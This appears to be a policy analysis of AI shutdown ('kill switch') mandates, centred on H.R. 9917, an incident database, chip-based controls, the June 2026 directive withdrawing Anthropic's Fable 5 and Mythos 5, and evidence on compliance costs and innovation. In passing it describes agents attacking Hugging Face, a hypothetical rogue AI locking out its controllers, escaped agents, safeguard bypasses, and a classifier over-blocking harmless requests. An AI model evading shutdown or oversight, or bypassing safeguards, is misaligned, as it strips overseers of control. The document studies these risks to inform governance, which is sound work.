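For each of the 972 cases without a stop, Perez asked whether one had been possible. In 340, somebody had the means and the authority but did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible but one element was missing, either legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases). Perez classified no incident as impossible to stop even in principle. This is weaker evidence against the trade groups than it sounds, because Perez counted a stop as possible even if someone would first have had to invent the technology.

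The overall figures suggest that legislators should worry more about authority than about engineering. For agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, the pattern reverses:

| How autonomous the system was | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 | 13% |
| Assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 42% |
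| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 86% |

This is probably because most of the non-agentic cases involve things like deepfakes or biased scores, which a platform or agency could stop by removing the content or no longer using the tool. An autonomous car about to hit something has to recognise the danger and brake by itself within seconds, so a court order would come too late. If agents generally resemble the car, a shutdown mandate addresses the right gap but requires technology that companies may not yet have.

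The figures for agents only weakly support that conclusion. Of the 30 agentic cases that lacked technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, one involved another kind of system, and only six involved software agents, the kind that attacked Hugging Face. This version of the database also predates that attack, and the attack does not fit the table well. OpenAI's failure on 27 June looks more like the 340 cases in which somebody had a way to stop the system and did not use it.

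#### How far to trust the coding

In about 80 percent of the retained cases, the two language models agreed on what had stopped a system. They agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.32 for feasibility, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez settled the disagreements using rules fixed in advance and personally decided the disputed cases involving agents or physical harm. Perez also checked 24 cases on which both models had agreed, deliberately chosen from the harder ones, and changed five.

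The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less certain. Perez has no measure of how well the two models agreed on it, and one coding rule pushed the result towards authority. Perez counted harms from AI-generated content on platforms as legal gaps, even though the study's own coding instrument noted that platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance. Giving that difficulty more weight would move many of the 506 cases into the technical category. The breakdown by autonomy was also exploratory, since Perez had not registered it as a hypothesis beforehand, and the models were less consistent in judging how autonomous a system was than what stopped it.

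The database is also biased, because it rarely includes cases where a developer quietly halts a system before it does harm. Legislators therefore can't use the 80 percent figure to estimate how often companies fail to stop dangerous systems. The reversal for agents is too large to disappear if a few cases were misclassified, but it is more useful as a reason to investigate software agents than for measuring them.

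### What governments would need

H.R. 9917 relies on the company to carry out an order. A government that wanted to halt dangerous AI work everywhere, including at companies that refused or hid what they were doing, would need far more. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes what that would take. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and favour preparing for an international halt.

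They divide the task into three capacities. Governments would have to be able to restrict training, for example by limiting the computing power a developer may use. They would also have to be able to restrict inference, which is the running of a trained model, and post-training, the further training that can give a finished model new abilities. If a dangerous model already exists, restricting inference would matter more than restricting training, because limits on training new models would do little about it.

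All three depend largely on control of the specialised chips that train and run large models. Barnett and colleagues list 35 measures and give preliminary estimates of how ready the technology is for each. They judge that 15 face no technological hurdle, including tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and applying controls to a whole data centre, such as switches that turn off its chips. Another 12 need significant effort. The remaining eight lack working prototypes or have important details that are still undefined. These include chips that enforce rules on their own use and software that reliably monitors what a chip is computing.

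Most of this list is irrelevant to the American bills, though critics could cite it as proof that a dependable shutdown is far off. The Secretary of Homeland Security would not need to track the world's chips to order OpenAI to stop a model on OpenAI's own servers. The harder measures would matter if a company defied the order, or if agents copied a model to machines the company did not control. In those cases a government would need power over the data centre, and Perez found no law in force that covers the servers, processors or electricity supply.

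One proposed remedy is a chip that works only while it holds a licence key, which an authority renews periodically. If the authority stopped renewing the key, the chip would stop working, wherever it was. This design would not depend on the cooperation of the agent or the company. But Barnett and colleagues put controls built into the hardware in their lowest category, so manufacturers couldn't yet supply them if a law required them now.

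### What would it cost?

Neither Andreessen Horowitz nor Bhargava estimates the cost of a shutdown capability, and Barnett and colleagues grade readiness but don't estimate its cost. OpenAI says its response to the attack came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no figure, and the response covered much more than a stop function. The company paused one stage of training for its latest models, rebuilt its isolation and monitoring, and moved staff to safety work. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

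The extra expense should be small for a hosted chatbot. The company already needs to start and stop its servers, close accounts and replace faulty versions, and some business customers now ask for stop controls in their contracts. A legal duty would add documentation, testing and perhaps an audit.

Agents would cost more, mainly because a company has to watch them continuously. The monitoring models use computing power, and someone has to be on duty at all hours to answer alerts. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours. If a company kept ten such posts and each person cost $500,000 a year, it would spend $25 million annually. That is 5 percent of revenue for the smallest company that H.R. 9917 would cover, and just over 1 percent for one that earned $2 billion from its models. These numbers are assumptions, but if they are roughly right,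 staffing would be a significant expense for a firm near the threshold and a minor one for the largest laboratories.

False alarms could cost more than the staff. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, work stops if responders can't explain an alert in time, which could idle thousands of expensive processors during a long training run. A company can reduce this cost by making its monitor less sensitive, but would then miss more real incidents. A law that required only an off switch would leave that trade-off to the company. This would keep compliance cheap, but the law would do little to prevent another decision like the one on 27 June.

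## Could a shutdown power do more harm than it prevents?

A shutdown can do damage even when it works as intended, because it cuts off customers who were using the system harmlessly. The mechanism may also give attackers a new way to cause an outage, and officials may order a shutdown on weak evidence or to punish a company they dislike. SB 1047 raised mainly the first two concerns because it gave no official the power to order a shutdown, whereas H.R. 9917 raises all three.

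### Harm to people who depend on the system

Six days after Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, the Washington Examiner published an essay against it that the International Center for Law & Economics lists among its affiliates' work. The essay's hypothetical example is a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control while planes are in the air, is attacking the electricity grid, and has locked out its human controllers by changing the passwords on its own servers. The essay argues that a kill switch would not solve this problem and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. It recommends that regulators concentrate on testing, security and resilience instead.

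The locked-out controllers are a good argument against a switch that the AI can reach, and engineers can partly avoid this problem by putting the controls elsewhere. The danger to infrastructure is harder to prevent through design. Suppose an electricity company uses a hosted model to forecast demand, and the developer stops the model because another customer's agent has gone wrong. The company loses its forecasts within seconds, even if the switch works as intended. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on whether its staff can manage without the model.

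O'Brien, Ee and Williams described this problem in *Deployment corrections* (2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy when far fewer businesses relied on AI. They wanted developers to be able to shut models down, but warned that doing so could break customers' applications and, in some industries, cause deaths. They also feared that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model as more customers relied on it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days because it made things up, but neither had been available long enough for other firms to build much on it. A company that withdraws a widely used model may lose customers to less cautious competitors, and its shareholders may press it to keep the model running.

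This reluctance is also an argument for a mandate. As more people depend on a model, shutting it down does more harm, but the developer also becomes more likely to wait too long before stopping something dangerous. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, who considers a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" but thinks companies' incentives discourage them from using one. A shutdown order would take that decision away from the company, but it would not protect the customers.

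#### Stopping less, falling back and starting again

A graduated response can spare many customers by restricting only part of a service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers also keep a list of approved customers, such as emergency services and energy companies, and leave them connected while restricting everyone else. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, people use a model's agents to destabilise a small country's government. The developer limits how many requests customers can make per hour, exempts the approved ones and lifts the limit several months later.

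This approach has limits. In another scenario, attackers have found a way around a model's filters and are extracting instructions for an airborne form of rabies. The developer considers keeping approved customers connected but withdraws the model from everyone, because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It gives safety-critical customers priority in switching to weaker systems or human operators.

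In *AI Kill Switches*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) similarly advise officials to find the least disruptive measure that will halt an incident. They accept that an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require a broader measure.

Lieu describes H.R. 9917 in much the same way: "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do." But the bill's text does not require officials to try a narrower step first. The clause on orders also does not address the harm an order could do, including to critical infrastructure, or guarantee users time to prepare. Congress could fix much of this by requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security to choose the least disruptive measure likely to work and to weigh its effect on essential services.

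Customers also need a fallback when a model is shut down. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its other models stayed available, so customers could switch to those. But an earlier model may share the fault that led to the shutdown. Perez therefore includes fallbacks that do not depend on AI among the proposed reforms. These offer the best protection, but they are expensive because a hospital or power company would have to employ people who can do the work by hand and keep them in practice.

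Finally, the developer needs a plan for turning the model back on. In the rabies scenario, it trains its defences against the attack, tests them, perhaps asks outside experts to confirm the results, and then restores service. Customers who know the conditions for a restart can decide whether to wait or switch to another provider. All these measures work best when the developer knows who depends on its model, which can be hard to find out because many people use a model through another company's product.

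### Would an off switch help attackers?

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* calls the proposed switch a backdoor, a weakness deliberately built into a system. The US National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while guaranteeing the government access to them. According to the article, researchers found a flaw in 1994 that let unauthorised parties exploit the chip's backdoor.

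The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker than it looks. As the article acknowledges, the chip threatened the secrecy of messages, whereas an off switch threatens the availability of a service. The chip's best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access, but it did not let outsiders read other people's messages. The Clipper Chip is therefore better evidence that a mandated control can fail to work than that it will give criminals access.

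An attacker who took over a hosted model's off switch could shut the model down and demand a ransom to restore it, or disable a company's AI-based defences just before attacking the company. The switch alone would not give the attacker the model's weights or the customers' messages.

Companies that host AI models can already shut them down, and a thief with the right credentials presumably could too. Anthropic, for example, took two models offline within hours in June 2026. H.R. 9917 would mostly require such companies to keep controls they already have. The Secretary would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out, so the bill does not require a government connection to the controls. The Clipper Chip, by contrast, had government access built into the device.

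A mandate could still add risks, depending on how companies complied. A company might replace scattered controls with a single console that stops everything, which would work faster in an emergency but also attract more attackers. Criminals might forge a shutdown order, and the bill provides no way for staff to check that an order is genuine. Regulators would probably also hold documents describing how each company's controls work. The bill exempts nonpublic information in company submissions from public-records requests, but a hacker could still steal it.

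The risk is greatest for chips that need an authority's continuing permission to run. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that has proposed such chips, says existing versions would need stronger protection against sophisticated attempts to get around them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that a chip might need a message from the authorities every minute. An attacker could shut down that chip just by blocking the messages, and a fault at the authority could stop every such chip at once. Neither SB 1047 nor H.R. 9917 would require chips like these.

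A well-protected off switch can also improve security by limiting what a hijacked agent can do. Axios reports that one company sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs to reach its goals.

The CyberScoop article also asks why a foreign government would run American agents if their developers had to keep a remote kill switch ready. The worry is reasonable, but an American company that hosts a model can already cut off foreign customers. In June 2026 those customers learned that the US government could force a company to cut them off without an AI Kill Switch Act.

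### The June 2026 directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that seemed to ask for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

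The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The order took effect immediately, and an Axios headline that Perez cites put the company's deadline at 90 minutes. Because it could not single out foreign users, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

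#### The reason and Anthropic's objections

The department cited national security. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a bypass. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that no company could yet make a model impossible to trick, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

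Sacks described the danger very differently, saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. When the company later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, all of them could produce the same demonstration. These results suggest that withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere, at least through this technique. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government published no evidence against it.

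#### Was the directive lawful?

Three days after the directive arrived, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote in Lawfare that the department had probably used the Export Administration Regulations. These rules let the department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation. They also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein says it had never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

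Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but doubted that it covered a ban on all foreign access. The regulations apply most clearly to a model's weights, but customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would have affected only foreign employees. The government could arguably also control dangerous outputs, such as information for building cyberattack tools. But export controls have not traditionally covered software that foreigners use over the internet, and in January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend them to remote access. To justify a complete ban, the department would have had to show that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous outputs, a claim Anthropic disputed.

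#### How access returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Customers who used it through other companies' cloud platforms waited a little longer.

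In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also agreed to give the government earlier access to future models, share information about serious bypasses and provide computing power for government testing.

#### What the withdrawal cost customers

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much the order harmed customers. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 had waited 14 days. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic relations, argues that the order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans, and complains that it came without warning or a transition period. The order plausibly did hurt defenders, because Anthropic had reserved Mythos 5 for them, but no figures show how much.

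Some problems continued after the order ended. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic sent blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, reports that some users found coding more restricted than before and basic biology questions censored.

The episode is a poor guide to how much damage could come from shutting down a model that customers have used for years. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but three days was too short for many businesses to build essential services on it. In that respect the case resembles the withdrawals of Tay and Galactica.

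#### Was it political?

The government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the directive and said events had proved the Pentagon right to throw Anthropic out.

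This does not establish that the directive was retaliation. The report that prompted it came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic was also not the only company under pressure, since OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest according to Perez. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted out of hostility or made a hasty but sincere judgement without seeing the directive or the department's findings.

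### One case, two lessons

For Lieu, the episode shows that the government already has a shutdown power and that Congress should give it rules.

Critics of the directive see it as a warning about how officials use shutdown powers. Transformer's opinion article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* asks who gets to use such a power and on what evidence, and calls export control the government's fastest and "least answerable" instrument. The writer does not oppose regulation and supported earlier attempts to make AI oversight reviewable.

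Both readings are largely right. Defeating H.R. 9917 would not remove the risk of misuse, because the June power would remain. But officials in the June case acted within days on evidence they did not publish, and a new statute could make such orders more common unless it restrains them. H.R. 9917 probably would not have covered the June case.

The government's existing power is limited too. It worked in June because Anthropic obeyed. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that if an AI system escaped control, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity quickly. If companies did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Even then, cutting the grid connection might not work, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events. H.R. 9917 would add large fines for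 disobeying an order, but it gives the Secretary no way to stop the machines directly.

### What safeguards would a shutdown power need?

Klaassen and Frazier ask who could order a shutdown, of what, and why. The answers were uncomfortable in June, when the Commerce Department ordered foreign access to two models shut off over a national-security concern that the government did not explain. These questions matter more when the public is frightened, because officials have a stronger reason to act before they are sure. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

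Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for something similar in an essay published days before the directive, which Rozenshtein quotes. Amodei would let the government block a model if an outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". These demands lead fairly directly to a trigger, a standard of evidence and a right of review. A time limit would keep orders from lasting too long, and compensation would deal with mistaken ones.

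| Safeguard | June 2026 directive | H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger defined in advance | None published | Yes: a covered incident must have occurred, though some kinds require no harm |
| Evidence | Verbal evidence to Anthropic; no published finding | Partly: the Secretary must make a determination and report on it to Congress, but the bill sets no standard of proof and requires no outside assessment |
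| Time limit | None published | No |
| Review | None announced | Yes: the Secretary can reconsider, and a federal appeals court can review the order |
| Compensation | None announced | No |

#### Evidence

A demanding standard of proof could make the power useless in an emergency. As Nitzberg told Hall, people may have to decide before they have all the information. But a more consistent way of judging evidence would help. After the June dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a method for scoring bypasses of a model's safeguards. The draft considers four things:

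- how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

If Anthropic's tests were right, the June bypass would score very low on the first, because weaker models could do the same work. The obvious drawback is that the companies would be drafting the scale used to judge their own products. An independent body could apply the scale and report to the Secretary.

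The bill provides no such independence. The president can fire the Secretary, and the two officials the Secretary must consult, at will. Consultation might catch a factual mistake, but it probably would not stop a president determined to punish a company.

#### Time limits and review

A time limit would let officials act on incomplete evidence without allowing a hasty decision to last indefinitely. Federal courts already have a similar limit for temporary restraining orders issued without notice to the other side, which normally expire within 14 days unless the judge extends them for good reason. Under the same limit, the June directive would have expired on 26 June, the day the government allowed the first users back to Mythos 5. Officials would have had to justify keeping Fable 5 offline after that.

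H.R. 9917 sets no time limit on a shutdown order, so an order would last until the Secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside. The Secretary could refuse to reconsider by not answering, which might leave the company with no stated reasons to challenge. The bill also sets no deadline for the appeals court, so an outage as short as the one in June could end before the judges ruled. Only the company that receives the order could seek review under this procedure. A hospital that lost an essential service could not use it, even if the developer chose not to challenge the order.

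#### Compensation

A company that obeys a mistaken order loses revenue, and its customers lose a service they have paid for. Compensation would cover some of that loss and give officials a reason to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. But it could also make them hesitate when a system is dangerous, and it would reward the developer of a faulty model. Congress could limit payments to orders that a court later found unlawful. Customers might instead seek a refund or credit from the developer. O'Brien and colleagues include a remedy for customers in their plan for restoring service, but they do not suggest the government pay for it.

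Stronger procedures would achieve little if officials could avoid them. H.R. 9917 would leave the government other ways to stop a model, including its export control powers. Unless Congress also restricted those powers, the Commerce Department could send another letter like the one in June, with none of the bill's safeguards.

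## Is there evidence that shutdown mandates slow innovation?

Nobody can yet directly measure how shutdown mandates affect innovation. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, H.R. 9917 is still a bill, and the EU has changed the timetable for several of its duties on high-risk systems. The trade groups' claim therefore rests on forecasts and on what happened after other kinds of regulation. They predict that compliance will take money from research, uncertainty will deter investors, companies will leave, and foreign rivals will gain.

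CalChamber made all four claims in its August 2024 flyer, which warned of a "potentially devastating impact on the entire AI ecosystem" but cited no economic study. That same month, CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) did promote one. The study forecast the effects of the whole bill, and its forecast cannot be checked against events because the bill was vetoed.

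### Would compliance take money from research?

The largest figures come from Crenshaw and Richards (2025), who estimated for the US Chamber of Commerce that applying Colorado's AI law nationwide could mean up to 713,000 fewer jobs and $53.7 billion less output by 2030. The Colorado law is about algorithmic discrimination, and the estimate does not cover a shutdown requirement.

The Chamber started from a 1 percent fall in productivity that the Common Sense Institute had projected for Colorado, and used a commercial economic model to estimate the national effect. The estimated job losses follow from that assumption and do not test it. When the Chamber instead assumed that small businesses' AI investment would slow by 0.17 percent, it estimated 92,000 lost jobs, about an eighth as many. The state and national projections are also hard to reconcile. The institute expected Colorado to lose $7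 billion of output by 2030, which is 13 percent of the Chamber's national loss, although Colorado produces only about 2 percent of American output.

Crenshaw and Richards also wrote that new California rules on privacy, cybersecurity and automated decisions would cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* quotes a breakdown of first-year costs for rules of this kind in California: about $2 billion for cybersecurity audits, $835 million for automated decision-making, $369 million for updates to existing privacy rules and $207 million for risk assessments. Cybersecurity audits account for nearly 60 percent of the total, and none of the four costs comes from a requirement to be able to shut down a model.

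European estimates are more relevant because the EU AI Act requires a stop button on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) used a hypothetical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. It listed the tasks each proposed requirement would create, estimated the minutes each would take and priced the time at €32 an hour. For example, it estimated that meeting the training data requirement would take about 5,180 minutes and cost €2,763.

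SQ Magazine's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Statistics* reports a total compliance cost of €29,277 a year per system, about 17 percent of the system's development cost. Human oversight makes up €7,764 of that total, or about 5 percent of the development cost. A stop button is one part of human oversight, so it should cost less.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used this method to reach a much larger estimate. It calculated that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. CEPS (2021), the research institute that had led the Commission's study, disputed the resulting headlines. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the think tank's author, Ben Mueller, had included the cost of setting up a quality management system, which can run to hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission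 staff had left it out because they thought most AI companies already had one. Mueller said the debate depended on how many systems would count as high-risk.

The most relevant estimate for frontier developers is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which estimated the cost of the European Parliament's proposed duties for general-purpose models, the strictest version then under negotiation. The organisation assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months to evaluate each model, an outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 1047, compliance would cost about €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent of an investment of nearly €2 billion. For a model trained with a hundredth as much computation, it would cost 1.34 percent of the investment.

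The Future Society favours stricter rules, and it calls its numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations. It compared the costs with the price of buying all the chips, which gives smaller percentages than comparing them with the cost of renting. Still, €1.4 million is less than 2 percent of the $100 million of rented computing power in the American bills.

The Commission's study and The Future Society differ mainly in how they assume compliance costs grow. The Commission's study assumes that a system twice as expensive costs twice as much to bring into compliance, which gives about €40 million for a €234 million model. The Future Society treats costs as mostly fixed and arrives at about €1 million for the same model. The fixed-cost assumption is more plausible for an off switch, because the cost of building one doesn't rise in proportion to training spending. The cost of continuous monitoring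 lies somewhere in between, since it grows with the number of agents a company runs.

Neither estimate includes a duty like the one in H.R. 9917, and evaluating a model is different from maintaining the ability to shut it down. The estimates still suggest that a frontier developer could afford the paperwork, but they leave out the larger cost of monitoring agents around the clock.

Automation may also reduce some of the expense. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that future AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision, which would weaken the trade-off between safety and innovation. A model could update the inventory of checkpoints or draft incident reports. Automation would save less on the shutdown itself, because a company has good reasons not to let an AI system control the mechanism meant to stop it.

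### How large are the fines?

For a company that earns exactly $500 million a year from its model, the maximum fine of $2 million a day is 0.4 percent of annual revenue. The $20 million maximum for violating the section on orders is 4 percent. The shares shrink quickly for larger companies:

| Annual revenue from the model | $2 million for one day | $2 million a day for 30 days | $20 million for one day |
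|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.4% | 12% | 4% |
| $2 billion | 0.1% | 3% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

These figures are maximum fines and don't measure the cost of complying. A company that keeps the required controls and obeys orders pays no fine. Under the U.S. House bill, the Secretary must consider how serious the violation was, how far the company was to blame, whether it had broken the rules before, and whether it acted in good faith and reported the problem itself.

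An investor would care about the likely fine. If a company at the revenue threshold had a 5 percent chance each year of a ten-day violation, and the Secretary always charged the full $2 million a day, the expected fine would be $1 million a year, or 0.2 percent of revenue. A company that defied an order for weeks could face ruinous fines, but it could avoid them by obeying the order.

The revenue threshold could affect growth more than the fines do. A company has no compliance costs until its revenue reaches $500 million, when it has to meet the whole duty. If compliance cost $25 million a year, as in the earlier staffing example, a firm just below the threshold might put off a small expansion. It couldn't avoid the duty by splitting up, because the bill counts affiliates' revenue too. A fast-growing firm would have little reason to delay expanding for long, since the cost would soon be a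 small share of its sales.

### Does uncertainty deter investors?

A company may wait for the details of a rule even if complying turns out to be cheap. In October 2026, Tomkowitz wrote that businesses cannot work out the cost of complying with New York City's proposals because the standards don't yet exist. The same objection applies to H.R. 9917, which leaves most of the capability duty to a later rule. The bill also lets officials redefine the covered companies every year, so a start-up with $200 million in revenue could not be sure of staying exempt.

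How much a company gains by waiting for a rule to be settled depends on what it would have to redo if it guessed wrong. If a rule might require different training data, a developer that went ahead could waste the whole training run. Shutdown controls sit mostly in the servers and software around a model, so a developer could usually change them without training the model again. Uncertainty about a requirement to build these controls should therefore delay fewer projects than uncertainty about rules for the model itself. Investors may still worry that an order to shut down would lose a company months of revenue, however well it has prepared.

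The best evidence that investors react to technology rules comes from privacy law. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin, Leccese and Wagman, NBER, 2025) uses 97,717 venture capital deals made between 2014 and 2019 to compare how investment changed in the United States and 24 EU countries after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. The monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 percent relative to US deals, and the amount invested fell by 13 percent. The paper estimates the loss at about $1.6 billion a year.

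New ventures and companies that worked with data suffered most. The average distance between lead investors' headquarters and the EU ventures they backed fell by 14 percent, and American investors more often joined deals that Europeans led. European investors showed no statistically significant pullback, and the pullback by American investors eased over time.

The trade groups can fairly cite this as evidence that a rule can deter investment before anyone knows its full cost. But GDPR applies to almost any company that handles personal data, including the smallest, while H.R. 9917 would exempt the kind of young ventures that lost the most funding after GDPR, unless CISA lowered the thresholds. The 21 percent figure is therefore a reason to think the bill could reduce investment, but a poor guide to how much.

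Investors have made similar predictions about AI law. Vestbee reported that more than thirty founders and venture investors signed an open letter in 2025 arguing that the EU AI Act would "discourage investment, and ultimately leave Europe behind". The European Commission has since conceded that its digital rules cost more than they need to. Its *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) proposed changes that the Commission said could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Those savings cover digital regulation in general, not shutdown requirements.

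*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) measures patents instead of investment, using 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. It compares the average number of AI patent applications in 2016–20 with the number in 2021, the year the Commission proposed the AI Act. Applications grew by 98 percent in the EU, 79 percent in the United States and 102 percent in the rest of the world. The paper concludes that the Act did not suppress innovation.

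The data are too limited to support that conclusion. In 2021 the Act was three years from adoption and no company had to comply with it, so the comparison can at most show how inventors reacted to a proposal. Tomić and Dragičević also compared the EU's share of AI patents with a weighted mix of other countries and found it 3.8 percentage points higher than expected. When they ran the same test on countries without the Act, differences of that size were common (p = 0.58). Patent counts also don't capture start-ups that were never founded.

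Their long-run comparison of 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 is more informative. They estimated that regulation explained about 2 percent of the gap between EU and US research spending as a share of output, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4 to about 10 percent. Divided capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding explained far more. This counts against the idea that regulation is the main reason Europe trails, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI law, because they measured regulation with a general index of product market rules.

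A more recent case is California's SB 53, which requires disclosure but not a shutdown capability. It became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. In February 2026, venture investors put $189 billion into start-ups worldwide, the highest monthly total on record, according to HumanXAI (2026). OpenAI received $110 billion of it, Anthropic $30 billion and Waymo $16 billion, all based in California.

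That investment is hard to reconcile with a general flight of capital from regulated frontier developers. It does not show what smaller companies experienced, because those three deals left only $33 billion for all other companies worldwide. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that a few very large deals account for about 73 percent of the value of global AI investment. Such concentration can badly distort totals. In the paper's example, IT infrastructure received 65 percent of AI venture capital in Europe in 2025, but only 28 percent in EU member states alone.

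### Would companies leave, and would foreign rivals gain?

The US Chamber had already predicted departures when the Commission consulted on AI rules, warning that small firms would "either avoid investing in perceived 'high risk' areas or deploy their solutions abroad". Of the 408 position papers in that consultation, 344 did not explicitly mention cost.

The Chamber's more recent argument undercuts the prediction. Crenshaw and Richards write that companies operating nationwide effectively have to follow the strictest state law, wherever they are based. If so, moving an office from San Francisco to Austin would achieve little, because the company would still want to sell to Californians. Crenshaw and Richards also name no company that has left a state over its AI law.

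Companies have fewer places to move as other governments adopt similar rules. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that New York closely aligned its frontier model law with California's within months. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that these two laws, along with bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, share core priorities with rules abroad. This doesn't prove that a shutdown duty would spread as quickly, since neither California's law nor New York's contains one.

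Moving abroad might not exempt a company from H.R. 9917, because the bill's definition of a covered company does not depend on where the company is based. A laboratory that moved to London and kept selling to Americans could still be covered, though American officials would find it harder to inspect its servers or collect a fine.

Patent records indicate roughly where AI inventors and the companies that own their work are. Tomić and Dragičević found that in every year from 2018 to 2022, European applicants filed more AI patents on American inventions than American applicants filed on European ones. They treat this as evidence against a brain drain. However, Europe's lead fell from about 47 patents to 22 over those years, because American filings on European inventions more than doubled. This trend fits the predictions of EU regulation's critics better than the totals do, but the data don't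 link it to regulation.

CalChamber warned in its flyer that other countries would dominate AI and "may not play by the same rules". China is the obvious candidate, and Perez lists two sets of Chinese rules among the seven instruments with a binding stop requirement. Those rules apply to AI services and are not the same as H.R. 9917, but they make it wrong to assume that China has no stop duty at all.

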